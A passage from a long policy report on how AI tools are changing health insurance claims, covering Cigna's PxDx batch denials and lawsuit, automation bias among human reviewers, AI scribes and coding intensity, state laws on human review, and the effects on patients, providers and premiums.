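The test gives little information about bot wars because it scored the agents on following the correct procedure, not on winning the payment. A future version could reward the provider's agent for each dollar paid and the insurer's agent for each dollar withheld, then measure how the number of messages they exchange changes as the cost per message falls.

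## Whether human reviewers still decide

However much of the work software does, a doctor usually signs the clinical note, and a doctor employed by the insurer usually signs the denial. Both sides cite these signatures when critics say that machines are making the decisions, but a signature's value depends on what the doctor did before signing.

To decide a case herself, a reviewer needs enough time to consider it, the training to judge what she reads, and the original record, because a summary may leave out the fact that matters. She also has to be free to disagree with the software without missing a target or losing pay. According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, Mello and her co-authors think insurers' reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives.

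### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of doctors signing denials with little review is Cigna's use of PxDx, its fixed list of procedures and diagnoses. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

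Cigna's system marked a claim for denial when its codes didn't match the list, and a doctor signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken her about five years of full-time work at five minutes per claim.

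Former employees said the doctors didn't see patients' records, so they had nothing to apply their medical training to. Cigna also sent each medical director a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had closed. The scorecards could discourage doctors from taking more time on a case, although ProPublica doesn't report that Cigna punished anyone for overruling the list.

Speed made the denials worth issuing. Former executives said an ordinary medical denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A proper review would probably have cost more than that, and until then Cigna had simply paid for the test. Cheap denials, like the cheap appeals described earlier, make it worthwhile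 to contest claims that were once too small to dispute.

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple code-matching software and not AI. In a longer fact sheet, Cigna says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that a doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a corrected diagnosis. The check happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care, and Cigna says providers in its network shouldn't bill the patient for a refused test.

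The 94% figure is compatible with the reported number of denials. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, Cigna ran about five million claims through PxDx in those two months. But a high approval rate doesn't show how carefully doctors handled the claims they denied.

In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" at that step. Even by Cigna's account, the doctor didn't need to open the patient's chart. Without the chart, she couldn't tell whether a test was unnecessary or the clinic had forgotten to code the reason for it.

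Cigna's best argument is that comparing two codes doesn't require a doctor, and that Medicare also refuses claims whose codes don't match. That is reasonable for a coding error. But Cigna told patients in its letters that their tests were not "medically necessary", which is a medical judgment, and many states require a doctor to review denials made on medical grounds.

### Where the lawsuit stands

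Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in federal court in California in July 2023. The judge dismissed their main claim, which sought the benefits, because they couldn't point to anything in their plans that required Cigna to cover the tests or barred it from using such a system. Three plaintiffs also lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

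Two claims survived. One is that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests. The other is based on California's unfair competition law and on a state statute that, the plaintiffs argue, requires licensed physicians to decide medical necessity. Cigna denies both and says the evidence will show that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but it didn't offer another figure in the joint report.

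In August 2026 the parties agreed to dismiss another plaintiff, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two, only one of whom has a claim under California law. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They asked the judge to schedule the briefs on class certification from October 29, 2026, to March 15, 2027. On that schedule the court is unlikely to decide before spring whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of other members, let alone whether the doctors' review was adequate. A similar case in Connecticut shares many of the same documents and witnesses.

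### How a prepared file steers the reviewer

PxDx gave reviewers little more than a pair of codes, whereas a language model can summarize the whole record and recommend a decision. Mello and colleagues argue that the human in the loop can still be "toothless," because the reviewer sees the model's recommendation before she has formed her own view.

Even an accurate summary can mislead by omission, as in the earlier example of the patient's fall. If the software also recommends a denial, the reviewer starts with a conclusion and facts chosen to fit it. She can agree with one click, but to disagree she has to suspect that something is missing and search the record for it. Bair makes a similar point about Medicare's WISeR trial, where software could become the "default gatekeeper" even though a clinician must make every recommendation against payment.

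Mello and colleagues also worry about whether reviewers have the competence and freedom to make their own decisions. Insurance staff who work on claims often lack clinical training and are under severe time pressure, and some insurers may push reviewers to follow the software's recommendations. The researchers' direct evidence on how well staff understand AI comes from their assessment of tools at Stanford's own hospitals, where some of the administrative staff who prepare coverage requests knew very little about how generative AI works or where it fails. Staff at insurers may be no better prepared, but the researchers didn't test them.

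Checking the tools could catch these problems, but Mello and colleagues consider meaningful oversight unrealistic at insurers that have adopted AI very quickly, and cite one large insurer with 1,000 tools. That number comes from a Wall Street Journal report on UnitedHealth's AI "use cases", only some of which involve claims. "Unrealistic" may also be too strong. Spending 20 working days a year checking each of 1,000 tools would take about 80 people, which UnitedHealth could afford. The more likely problem is that nothing forces insurers to check their tools.

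Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI, and only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients. A doctor who receives a denial therefore usually can't tell whether to challenge the reviewing doctor's judgment or a faulty AI summary.

### The doctor who signs the draft

The doctor who signs an AI-written note starts with a big advantage over the insurer's reviewer because she was at the visit and can compare the draft with what she remembers. She also has the training to spot a clinical error and the authority to change any sentence.

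In the Abridge study, Aslim and colleagues found that doctors left 80% to 90% of the generated text unchanged in the notes they kept. Compared with their first month, doctors were about 5 percentage points more likely to keep an AI-written note in months two to five, and about 12 points more likely in months six to twelve. As they gained experience, they also accepted a larger share of the text and rated the notes slightly higher.

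Aslim and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors learn to structure their visits so that the software produces better notes, and come to treat it as a partner. They may well be right, since a doctor who has learned to say her findings aloud should get a better draft and have less to correct. Doctors also discarded most drafts, so the ones they kept were presumably the better ones.

But the same figures would appear if doctors had stopped reading closely. A doctor who leaves 85% of a 400-word note unchanged has altered 60 words. Nobody can tell from that whether she read the other 340 and found them correct or only skimmed them. Nobody can tell from the ratings either, because doctors rated only about 8% of notes, and a doctor who misses an error has no reason to give the note a lower rating.

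Abridge's models don't learn automatically from a doctor's edits, so her earlier edits can't explain why she makes fewer later. But the company releases improved versions, which could explain part of the decline.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking the drafts against the transcripts, which the network deletes after 30 days. They could measure what share of the statements unsupported by the transcript each doctor corrected. If experienced doctors corrected the same share as beginners, their lighter editing would reflect better drafts. If they corrected a smaller share, they would be checking less.

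Lack of time is probably the biggest obstacle to a doctor's review of an AI scribe's note, since many clinics buy scribes to save time. She is free to change the note, but doing so can cost her money. For example, deleting a treatment plan that she mentioned only in passing might lower the visit's billing level from 4 to 3.

A hospital coder who works from the signed note is in a weaker position because she wasn't at the visit. If the recording is gone, she can't find out whether a sentence in the note came from the patient or the software.

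### What experiments show about reliance on AI

Automation bias is the habit of accepting an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to insurance review. It took place at Headway, a large network of mental health providers where McLeod works.

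Ten licensed therapists check notes from patients' first appointments against a 13-item list, which includes whether the note records a history of trauma. In August 2025 the company began showing them a language model's answer for each item, with an explanation, before they gave their own. McLeod and colleagues compared 9,711 notes from the four months before the change with 2,677 from the two months after.

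On average, the therapists passed about 2% more items, but changes on individual items ranged from a fall of 35% to a rise of 35%. On the items that changed most, the therapists agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time. They became much stricter about treatment plans and more lenient about histories of trauma and self-harm.

The AI may have improved the therapists' judgments, since a patient's trauma can come up in several parts of a note and a tired reader could easily miss it. Or the therapists may have deferred to the software. McLeod and colleagues can't tell which happened, because nobody graded the notes independently. The company also didn't assign the tool at random, so the later notes may have differed from the earlier ones.

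Even so, the result is troubling for anyone who relies on human review as a safeguard. These therapists' decisions seem to have changed with the software's, even though the therapists had the whole note, the right training and no targets for failing anyone. They also spent about 8 minutes on each note, only 8% less than before and some 400 times the reported average for a PxDx denial.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that shows more clearly what happens when the advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, for which the correct answers were known, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

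| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy is probably smaller in everyday work, because the researchers invented the suggestions and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which doctors also followed wrong advice from a language model.

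Other evidence is more reassuring. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online participants or tasks unlike the participants' own work, while all four without bias had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. People may check a machine's output more carefully when they know the subject and care about the answer.

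In medical coding, *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* reports a 13-week randomized trial in which ten certified coders worked faster with AI and were just as accurate. The group was small, and overall accuracy can stay the same even if coders accept some bad suggestions, as long as good suggestions correct as many of the coders' own mistakes.

These results suggest that reliance depends partly on whether reviewers have a reason to look for errors. Payment disputes give them little reason to look. Patients and providers appeal only about one in nine Medicare Advantage authorization denials, so a medical director who signs a mistaken denial will probably never learn of the error. A doctor who signs an inflated note will learn of it only if the insurer requests the record.

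The point at which a reviewer sees the AI's recommendation may also matter. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomized experiment, trainee teachers who made their own judgment before seeing an AI's recommendation were less likely to follow bad advice. An insurer could have its doctors work that way, but they would then have to read each file in full, and the software would save much less time.

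None of these experiments tested an insurer's own reviewers on coverage decisions, where the evidence would be most useful. Insurers could run such a test privately by mixing files with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary queue.

### When both files come from software

Automation on one side can give reviewers more time for the cases that need it. In the earlier example, a model approves 60 of 100 scan requests and sends the other 40 to a nurse. If she used to read all 100 in an eight-hour day, she now has 12 minutes for each of the 40 instead of just under five.

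The nurse keeps the extra time only if the number of requests stays the same and the insurer doesn't cut staff. If software makes requests so easy to send that 250 arrive each day, the model passes 100 of them to her and she is back to five minutes each. Each file may also be longer, since a program can attach 50 pages as easily as five. Bair notes that administrative technology is easier to expand than a clinical workforce, and the insurer's cheapest response is to give the nurse a summary of each file.

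By the time a human reviewer sees a request, several programs may have processed the patient's account. Suppose an insurer covers a knee operation only after six weeks of physiotherapy. The patient tells her doctor that she gave up after two weeks because it hurt. The AI scribe writes "physiotherapy without benefit". The clinic's software then writes in a letter that physiotherapy has failed, and the insurer's software marks the request as meeting the requirement.

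To the nurse, the letter and the summary appear to confirm each other, but both rely on the same sentence in the same note. The mistake could just as easily go against the patient. If the patient had completed eight weeks and the scribe had left that out, both documents would show the evidence as missing.

The nurse can lack a decisive detail even when every program in the chain is quite accurate, because small losses add up. If the note, the letter and the summary each preserve the detail 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, it reaches her in about 86% of cases.

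Opening the patient's record would solve this, but insurers generally don't have direct access to it. Stanford Health Policy points out that insurers have long relied on summaries, often written by office staff without clinical training. An AI-written letter may well be more complete than those summaries. But the clinic's staff had at least handled the chart, and now it's possible that nobody on either side has read it for the request.

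### What the law requires of the person

Most of the rules say who must make the decision. They say much less about how.

| Coverage | What the law requires | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A health professional must review denials based on medical necessity, and software can't decide without considering the patient's circumstances | Federal rules don't require plans to have a process for ensuring this |
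| Medicaid managed care | An individual with appropriate expertise must make the decision to deny | States can require reporting in their contracts with plans |
| Employer plans under federal law | "Full and fair" review, with no guidance yet on what that means for AI | Labor Department cases and lawsuits by members |
| California-regulated plans | A licensed physician or other qualified professional must decide medical necessity | Insurers must periodically assess their AI tools for accuracy |

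The Medicare Advantage rule dates from 2023, and KFF describes 2024 guidance clarifying it. California's law, SB 1120, took effect in January 2025 and bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. It also requires the professional who decides to consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

Other states have passed their own versions. Illinois requires that any denial based on medical necessity be made by a "clinical peer." Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorization to base the decision on the patient's clinical history. Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use AI, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated review system at any time. By early April 2026, at least 25 states had also issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the insurance commissioners' association. The bulletin allows regulators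 to ask how insurers test their AI systems.

Of the four conditions, these laws deal best with competence, because a regulator can easily check a licence. The California and Alabama laws partly require attention to the record, but an insurer could argue that a summary of the patient's history is enough. None of the requirements KFF describes sets a minimum time per case or protects a reviewer who often disagrees with the software.

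The statute the plaintiffs cite was already in force when licensed Cigna doctors signed each of the PxDx denials. Either a signature satisfied the statute, in which case the law did nothing to slow the batches, or it didn't, and the regulator still needed a leaked spreadsheet or a lawsuit to discover the violation. A new law requiring a human decision could have the same problem.

An insurer's computer logs would be better evidence than a signature of whether a reviewer decided a case. Cigna already counted how many cases each doctor cleared, so a regulator could have asked for the figures. Logs could also show how often reviewers overrule the software, although that number is ambiguous in the same way as the unedited text in Abridge's notes. If a reviewer never overrules the software, the software may be excellent or the reviewer may not be checking its output. The regulator would have to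 read some of the case files to find out which.

Enforcement has mostly come after the fact. KFF describes a Labor Department case alleging that a large administrator of employer plans denied claims in bulk without judging each one. The settlement created a fund for the affected members.

State laws generally leave out self-funded employer plans and mostly cover only decisions about medical necessity, so an insurer can deny a claim on administrative grounds without triggering them. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers "cumbersome", and in May 2026 KFF considered it an open question whether the health insurance protections would survive. Many insurers have voluntarily promised to have medical professionals review clinical denials, but checking whether they keep that promise is no easier than checking whether they follow the laws.

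### Human review was never a high standard

Insurers can fairly object that critics compare AI-assisted review with careful review of each claim by a doctor, which rarely happened. Before Cigna put the nerve test on its list, it paid all claims for the test "without review", according to its own presentation. For small claims, the realistic alternatives to a hurried denial were to pay automatically or to have software decide openly.

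A slower human review can also go wrong. Cigna used PxDx to refuse a claim from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, for a $350 vitamin D test. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. The test itself had revealed the deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

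The federal inspectors' audit of 2019 denials found that human oversights and errors in claims systems caused most of the wrongful payment denials. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* also describes high error rates for manual coding in countries where junior doctors and medical secretaries often do the work.

Human review isn't automatically safer than software. Well-tested software could make fewer mistakes than a tired reviewer, and it would at least apply the same rule to everyone. That is a reason to measure the software's errors and publish them, but it doesn't justify having a doctor sign decisions she hasn't made, because patients, judges and regulators will take her signature to mean that a person reviewed the case.

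## What patients, hospitals and insurers gain and lose

Going without a drug affects a patient the same way whether a doctor, a clerk or a program refused the request. Studies of authorization rules and denials therefore show what patients stand to lose, but they don't measure the effects of AI, and most use data from before insurers had language models.

### Access to care and delay

Good evidence shows that authorization rules keep some patients from getting drugs. The best comes from Medicare's drug benefit, which often assigns low-income members to a plan at random if they don't choose one. Plans restrict different drugs, so similar people can face different rules by chance. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) compared members in the same region and year whose plans all covered a given drug, but only some of whose plans required authorization for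 it. These members pay almost nothing for covered drugs, so price can't explain the difference in use between the two groups.

The requirement cut the number of people taking the drug by 26.9%. Roughly half of the people who no longer took it switched to a related drug, and the rest took nothing in its place. The reduction was smaller for high-benefit drug classes, which suggests that the rules screen out some low-value use. The reduction was slightly larger among older and non-white patients.

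Authorization rules can also interrupt treatment that has already started. In a study described by Harvard Medical School, Michael Anne Kyle and Nancy Keating looked at Medicare patients who were regularly taking an oral cancer drug when their plan began to require authorization for it. These patients got their next refill about 10 days later than patients whose plans hadn't changed the rule, and their odds of stopping the drug within 120 days were seven times as high. If 2% would otherwise have stopped, for example, about 12.5% would stop under the new rule.

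Kyle said most patients eventually resumed the drug. The study covered established, effective treatments, for which authorization has little to screen out. Kyle accepts that authorization can be justified for the growing number of cancer drugs that regulators approve on provisional evidence.

A newer analysis of 12,134 blood cancer patients, presented as a conference poster, suggests that long waits are common. *Most blood cancer patients initially denied coverage for oral medications* (Myshko, 2026) reports that Medicare plans initially rejected 64.9% of patients and commercial plans rejected 84.0%. Within 90 days, 85.0% of the Medicare patients had approval, but only 62.9% of the commercial patients did. The initial rejection rates may partly reflect how many of these drugs need authorization, since a pharmacy's claim can fail because the doctor hasn't sent the form yet. The 90-day figures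 are more worrying, although some patients without approval may have switched to another drug.

Patients' accounts support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. In *The Patient Experience of Prior Authorization for Cancer Care*, 22% of respondents said that prior authorization had prevented them from getting the care their team recommended. The researchers used a convenience sample, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

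Prior authorization also takes patients' time. The ASCO Post's *Prior authorization is burdensome for patients resulting in treatment delays* describes a survey of 1,201 cancer patients, 444 of whom handled their latest authorization themselves or through family. Half of those 444 spent up to a working day on it, and 12%, or about 4% of everyone surveyed, spent more than 40 hours.

The newest survey of doctors comes from the AMA, which campaigns against authorization rules on their behalf. Of the 1,000 practising doctors it surveyed in 2025, 95% said that requiring authorization delays necessary care, 79% said patients abandon treatment because of it, and 26% said it had led to a serious adverse event, such as a hospital admission, permanent impairment or death.

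Those answers show how many doctors reported harm, not how many patients were harmed. The doctors completed an average of 40 authorizations a week, or about 2,000 a year, so a doctor who had seen one serious event in a decade could truthfully be among the 26%. The survey is reasonable evidence that serious harm happens, but it can't show how often. It also relies on the doctors' own judgment of what caused the harm.

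Six in ten doctors worried that AI would increase denials. This figure measures opinion, and much of the trouble the doctors reported comes from older technology. According to Henry, in *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises*, only 24% said their record system offers electronic authorization for drugs, and the telephone is still the most common method of authorization for medical services.

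Automation could shorten these waits. Participants in the Optum Rx pilot at Cleveland Clinic, which PHTI cites, reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. Avoiding such a denial saves the patient from waiting while someone finds a document and sends the request again.

Appeals could also have fallen because people gave up contesting refusals, but the fall in paperwork denials makes the more favourable explanation likely. The published figures don't show how much sooner patients got their drugs. The two organizations were also cooperating on the same request, so the pilot is a poor guide to what happens when each side buys software to win disputes with the other.

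### Health

There is much less evidence about patients' health than about their access to care. Brot and colleagues tried to measure whether authorization rules made patients sicker, but their results were too imprecise to rule out either substantial harm or substantial benefit. The lottery in their study varied the rules for each drug separately, while a patient's health depends on all the drugs together.

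The best evidence against the claim that insurers' restrictions harm patients concerns care after a hospital stay. *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (Roy, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.5 million hospital stays from 2015 and 2021. It compared the kind of people who joined Medicare Advantage as it grew with similar people who stayed in traditional Medicare.

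Stays in skilled nursing facilities shortened in both groups, but by 6.3 days more in Medicare Advantage. Those patients did no worse on any outcome the researchers measured. Their death rate within 100 days was 0.3 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison, their readmission rate was 1.5 points lower, and they were slightly more likely to regain everyday abilities such as dressing and bathing.

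This is a good reason to doubt that shorter stays are harmful on average, but it doesn't show that any particular denial was safe, because a minority of patients may still have gone home too soon. The study left out patients who went first to inpatient rehabilitation or a long-term acute care hospital, the two types of care that Medicare Advantage plans refuse most often. It also didn't measure denials or the use of forecasting tools, and plans have other ways to shorten a stay, such as coordinating care at home.

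Matching patients by their recorded illnesses can also bias the comparison. If Medicare Advantage plans record more diagnoses for the same patient, their members will be matched with sicker people in traditional Medicare, and their outcomes will look better than they should. Comparing changes over time removes this bias only if the gap in recording stayed the same.

AI scribes could also affect patients' health. Dai and colleagues suggest that a more complete record might lead doctors to treat chronic conditions earlier, but they consider it unresolved whether better coding leads to better care. A false diagnosis in the record could harm the patient if the next doctor acts on it.

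No study appears to have examined how automation on both sides of a payment dispute affects patients' health. Researchers would need to know whether software wrote a patient's request, whether software reviewed it, and what happened to the patient afterwards, but hospitals and insurers hold those records separately.

### Patients' bills

The effect of a higher visit level on a patient's bill depends on the insurance, as the running example shows.

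| How the patient pays | Level 3 | Level 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat $25 per visit | $25 | $25 | $0 |
| 20% of the price (coinsurance) | $18 | $26 | $8 |
| The full price, until the annual deductible is met | $90 | $130 | $40 |

A patient who hasn't yet met the deductible pays the full price of the extra level. Hospital codes can add more to a patient's bill. The anaemia code in the caesarean example adds $1,150 to the price, so a woman who owes 20% would pay another $230, unless the stay had already brought her to her plan's annual out-of-pocket limit.

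People pay the rest of the cost through premiums, including those who never see a doctor. Suppose a plan has 10,000 members who average three office visits a year and pay 20% coinsurance. After their doctors adopt scribes, one visit in thirty moves from level 3 to level 4, roughly the change per visit at UCSF. Those 1,000 visits cost an extra $40 each, or $40,000 in total. The patients at those visits pay $8,000 and the plan pays $32,000, or $3.20 per member. If the insurer passes on the full amount, everyone's premium rises by $3.20 a year.

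Downcoding all 1,000 visits would reverse both effects on the insurer's books, but only the patients at those visits would be sure to benefit. Other members would benefit only if the insurer lowered premiums. In a self-funded plan, the employer would keep the $32,000 and could choose whether to share it with workers.

In Medicare Advantage, taxpayers bear much of the cost of additional diagnoses.

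### Premiums

Insurers are raising premiums, but the evidence that AI is a large part of the reason is weak. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) describes a PwC survey in which nearly 70% of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends inflating commercial costs for 2027. The plans projected a 9% rise in those costs. Their rankings are opinions about the providers they dispute payments with, and don't show how much of the projected rise comes from AI.

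Insurers on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces proposed a median premium increase of 15% for 2027, after a final median increase of 20% for 2026, according to *How Much and Why ACA Marketplace Premiums Are Going Up in 2027* (McGough, Ortaliza and colleagues, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Insurers propose a median ACA rate hike of 15% for 2027* reports that several insurers' filings cited more intense claims and general inflation among the causes. KFF Health News' *Priced Out* notes that more intense claims could mean sicker patients or AI that finds better-paying codes.

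The Blue Cross estimate of $942 million over two years for extra hospital coding, covered by Muoio, comes to less than $5 per member a year. If a plan spends $6,000 a year on each member, a 9% increase is $540. Even if AI caused all the extra hospital coding, it would explain roughly 1% of that increase. Outpatient coding would add to this, but no one has published a comparable estimate with a clear method.

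AI could still raise premiums by more than it has so far raised costs. Insurers set premiums in advance, and PHTI notes that they may charge more because they expect coding to intensify. If coding doesn't intensify as much as they expected, members will have overpaid, at least until the insurer corrects its rates or pays a rebate.

### Doctors' time and income

The evidence that scribes save time is fairly good, but the saving is modest. In the five-system *JAMA* study, doctors with scribes saved 16 minutes a day on documentation, or 10% of their documentation time, according to Mass General Brigham. Their total time in the record system fell by 13 minutes. Those who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time as other users.

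Time in the record system outside working hours did not change significantly, although less evening paperwork was one of the scribes' original selling points. Another evaluation, which PHTI cites, found a saving of only about two hours per doctor per year, whereas sixteen minutes a day comes to about 53 hours over 200 working days. Differences in how often doctors used the tool might explain some of the gap.

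Earlier studies found that scribes significantly reduce burnout. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the *JAMA* study, thinks the minutes saved are unlikely to explain the whole reduction. Dai and colleagues cite evaluations in which scribes also reduced mental load, which may matter more than the time saved. A doctor who no longer has to remember and type everything could finish at the same hour and still be less tired.

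Automation also helps billing offices that can't recruit enough staff. Tom Buckley of Virtua Health, a New Jersey hospital system, says software now waits for insurers' answers, which staff used to do by phone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘AI arms race’ reshaping healthcare*. Aron Klein of Carle Health, an eight-hospital system in Illinois, says adding coding and follow-up staff isn't always realistic because there are too few candidates. He also thinks insurers are well ahead because they have more money to invest.

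The effect of scribes on income is less certain. PHTI cites a health system where monthly revenue rose by $1,004 per provider after it deployed a scribe, six times the $167 in the *JAMA* study. The larger figure comes from a report distributed by Suki, the scribe's vendor, so the independent *JAMA* estimate is a better guide to how much more an ordinary clinic would earn.

### Which providers lose most

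Billing disputes cost doctors the most when they treat the poorest patients. Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues examined payment records from 90 million visits between 2013 and 2015 in *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*. They found that Medicaid refused payment for at least one service on 24% of initial claims, compared with 6.7% for Medicare and 4.1% for commercial insurers.

The researchers added the money that doctors never collected to the cost of trying to collect it, which they inferred from the denials that practices chose to pursue. The total was 17.6% of the value of a typical Medicaid visit, 4.7% in Medicare and 2.4% in commercial insurance. If Medicaid's price for a visit is $80, the doctor keeps about $66 after these losses and costs.

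Some doctors turn Medicaid patients away because of billing problems. Dunn and colleagues followed doctors who moved between states and found that they were less likely to accept Medicaid where billing was more troublesome. When the share of Medicaid revenue lost to billing problems rose by about ten percentage points, the chance that a doctor accepted Medicaid fell by 0.8 percentage points. A typical difference in fees between states changed that chance by 0.6 points. The researchers also compared clinics of the same medical group in different states, and found that billing problems still mattered, though less than fees.

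These patients lose access to care without appearing in any count of denials. The researchers estimate that Medicaid could cut the fees it pays doctors by 10% and its denial rate by 20%, keep the same number of doctors and save $10 a visit. The study predates today's AI tools, but it suggests that more doctors might accept Medicaid patients if software made claims cheaper to file correctly. Insurers that used software to refuse more claims would drive doctors away.

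Weinreb and Landon found a similar pattern among providers. They classed doctors and hospitals as safety-net providers if their share of low-income patients, measured mainly by Medicaid enrollment, was in the top fifth.

| Type of claim (2019) | Denied at first: safety-net | Denied at first: others | Denied in the end: safety-net | Denied in the end: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' services | 13.6% | 9.2% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
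| Inpatient | 18.3% | 14.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Outpatient | 13.3% | 12.9% | 5.6% | 6.3% |

On $10 million of inpatient claims, a safety-net hospital would lose $660,000 to final denials, while a hospital outside the safety net would lose $430,000. Outpatient claims are an exception because safety-net hospitals won back more of them.

The gap for hospitals hardly changed when the researchers adjusted both groups to have the same mix of insurers, so Medicaid's high denial rate doesn't fully explain it. Weinreb and Landon suggest that safety-net providers may have fewer billing staff, or too little bargaining power to get good contract terms. Their patients also move in and out of coverage more often. These providers might instead code more aggressively or deliver more low-value care, and the data didn't include the reasons for denials.

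Those explanations have different implications for AI. Software that catches errors would help a clinic that lacks billing staff, if the clinic could afford it, but would do little about a weak contract.

Insurers' response to higher coding could also hurt providers that didn't gain from it, like the clinic in the earlier example that never bought a scribe. PHTI says that providers without AI tend to be smaller, rural and independent, but the federal brief it cites covers hospitals' use of predictive AI in 2023 and 2024, which is only indirect evidence about who lacks scribes. Dai and colleagues think safety-net clinics with many Medicare Advantage patients are especially at risk, because Medicare's coding adjustment could cut payments for everyone.

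How much these providers lose depends on how payers respond. A cut in base rates reduces payment to every clinic, while downcoding aimed at unusually high billers would mostly spare a clinic whose billed visit levels hadn't risen. The argument is sound, but nobody has yet measured these losses.

### Insurers' spending and the cost of administration

Insurers' review saves them money. Brot and colleagues estimate that without authorization rules, annual drug spending in the program they studied would have been $96 per member higher, or 3.6%. The paperwork cost insurers and providers about $10 per member, a figure the researchers took from earlier studies. That cost would have to be nearly ten times as large to cancel the saving. Shi's study of hospital audits also found savings well above the administrative cost.

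Whether the rules are worthwhile depends on how much patients valued the drugs they went without. Brot and colleagues estimated this from how similar people responded to drug prices. The loss was about $56 per member a year if the rules deterred only the patients who valued the drugs least, and about $207 if they deterred patients at random. Subtracting the loss and the paperwork costs from the $96 leaves a net gain of about $30 in the first case and a net loss of about $121 in the second. Both estimates rely on willingness to pay, which is an imperfect guide to medical need.

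The effort of filling in the form screens out some requests. A doctor who expects little benefit from a drug may not bother, so a completed form is some evidence that the patient needs the drug. If software completes the form in seconds, doctors will send it for patients they would once have switched to another drug. Some of those patients will get a better treatment, and the insurer will lose some of its savings. Participants in PHTI's workshop raised this possibility, but nobody has measured it.

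Cheaper paperwork could also encourage insurers to restrict more drugs. The rules that Brot and colleagues studied applied to only about 4% of prescriptions, mostly for expensive drugs. In a simulation that extended the rules to every drug, the added paperwork cost more than the rules saved. If both sides used software, a rule for a cheap drug might save more than it costs, and many more patients would need approval that could be refused.

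Evidence on the total cost of administration is the weakest of all, since nobody has yet shown that AI lowers the cost per claim. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, forecasts that AI will "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term but save money later, as Hughes reports in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (2026).

The AMA's surveys are weak evidence on the providers' side, but they give no sign that AI has yet made prior authorization quicker. In 2024, doctors and their staff spent 12 hours a week on about 43 authorizations per doctor, according to *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience*. In the 2025 survey, they spent 13 hours on 40. The time per request rose from about 17 minutes to about 20, which is within the error expected when people estimate their own time. Neither survey counted the insurers'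 time.

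## Proposals to limit escalation

In the contest model, neither the clinic nor the insurer gains if it alone gives up its software. Proposals to limit escalation therefore try to change the rules for both sides. Hardly anyone has tested these proposals on disputes involving AI, so the arguments for most of them rely on older programmes and on reasoning about incentives.

### Lowering the price of higher codes

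Paying less for higher codes would reduce what providers gain by billing them and what insurers gain by disputing them. Participants in PHTI's workshop generally supported changing prices. In the near term, insurers could pay less for selected DRGs and for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding suddenly intensifies. Later, they could revalue visits and hospital stays to reflect how AI changes the time and effort involved. Allison Oakes of Trilliant also asked in an interview with Healthcare Innovation whether some visit codes need new prices.

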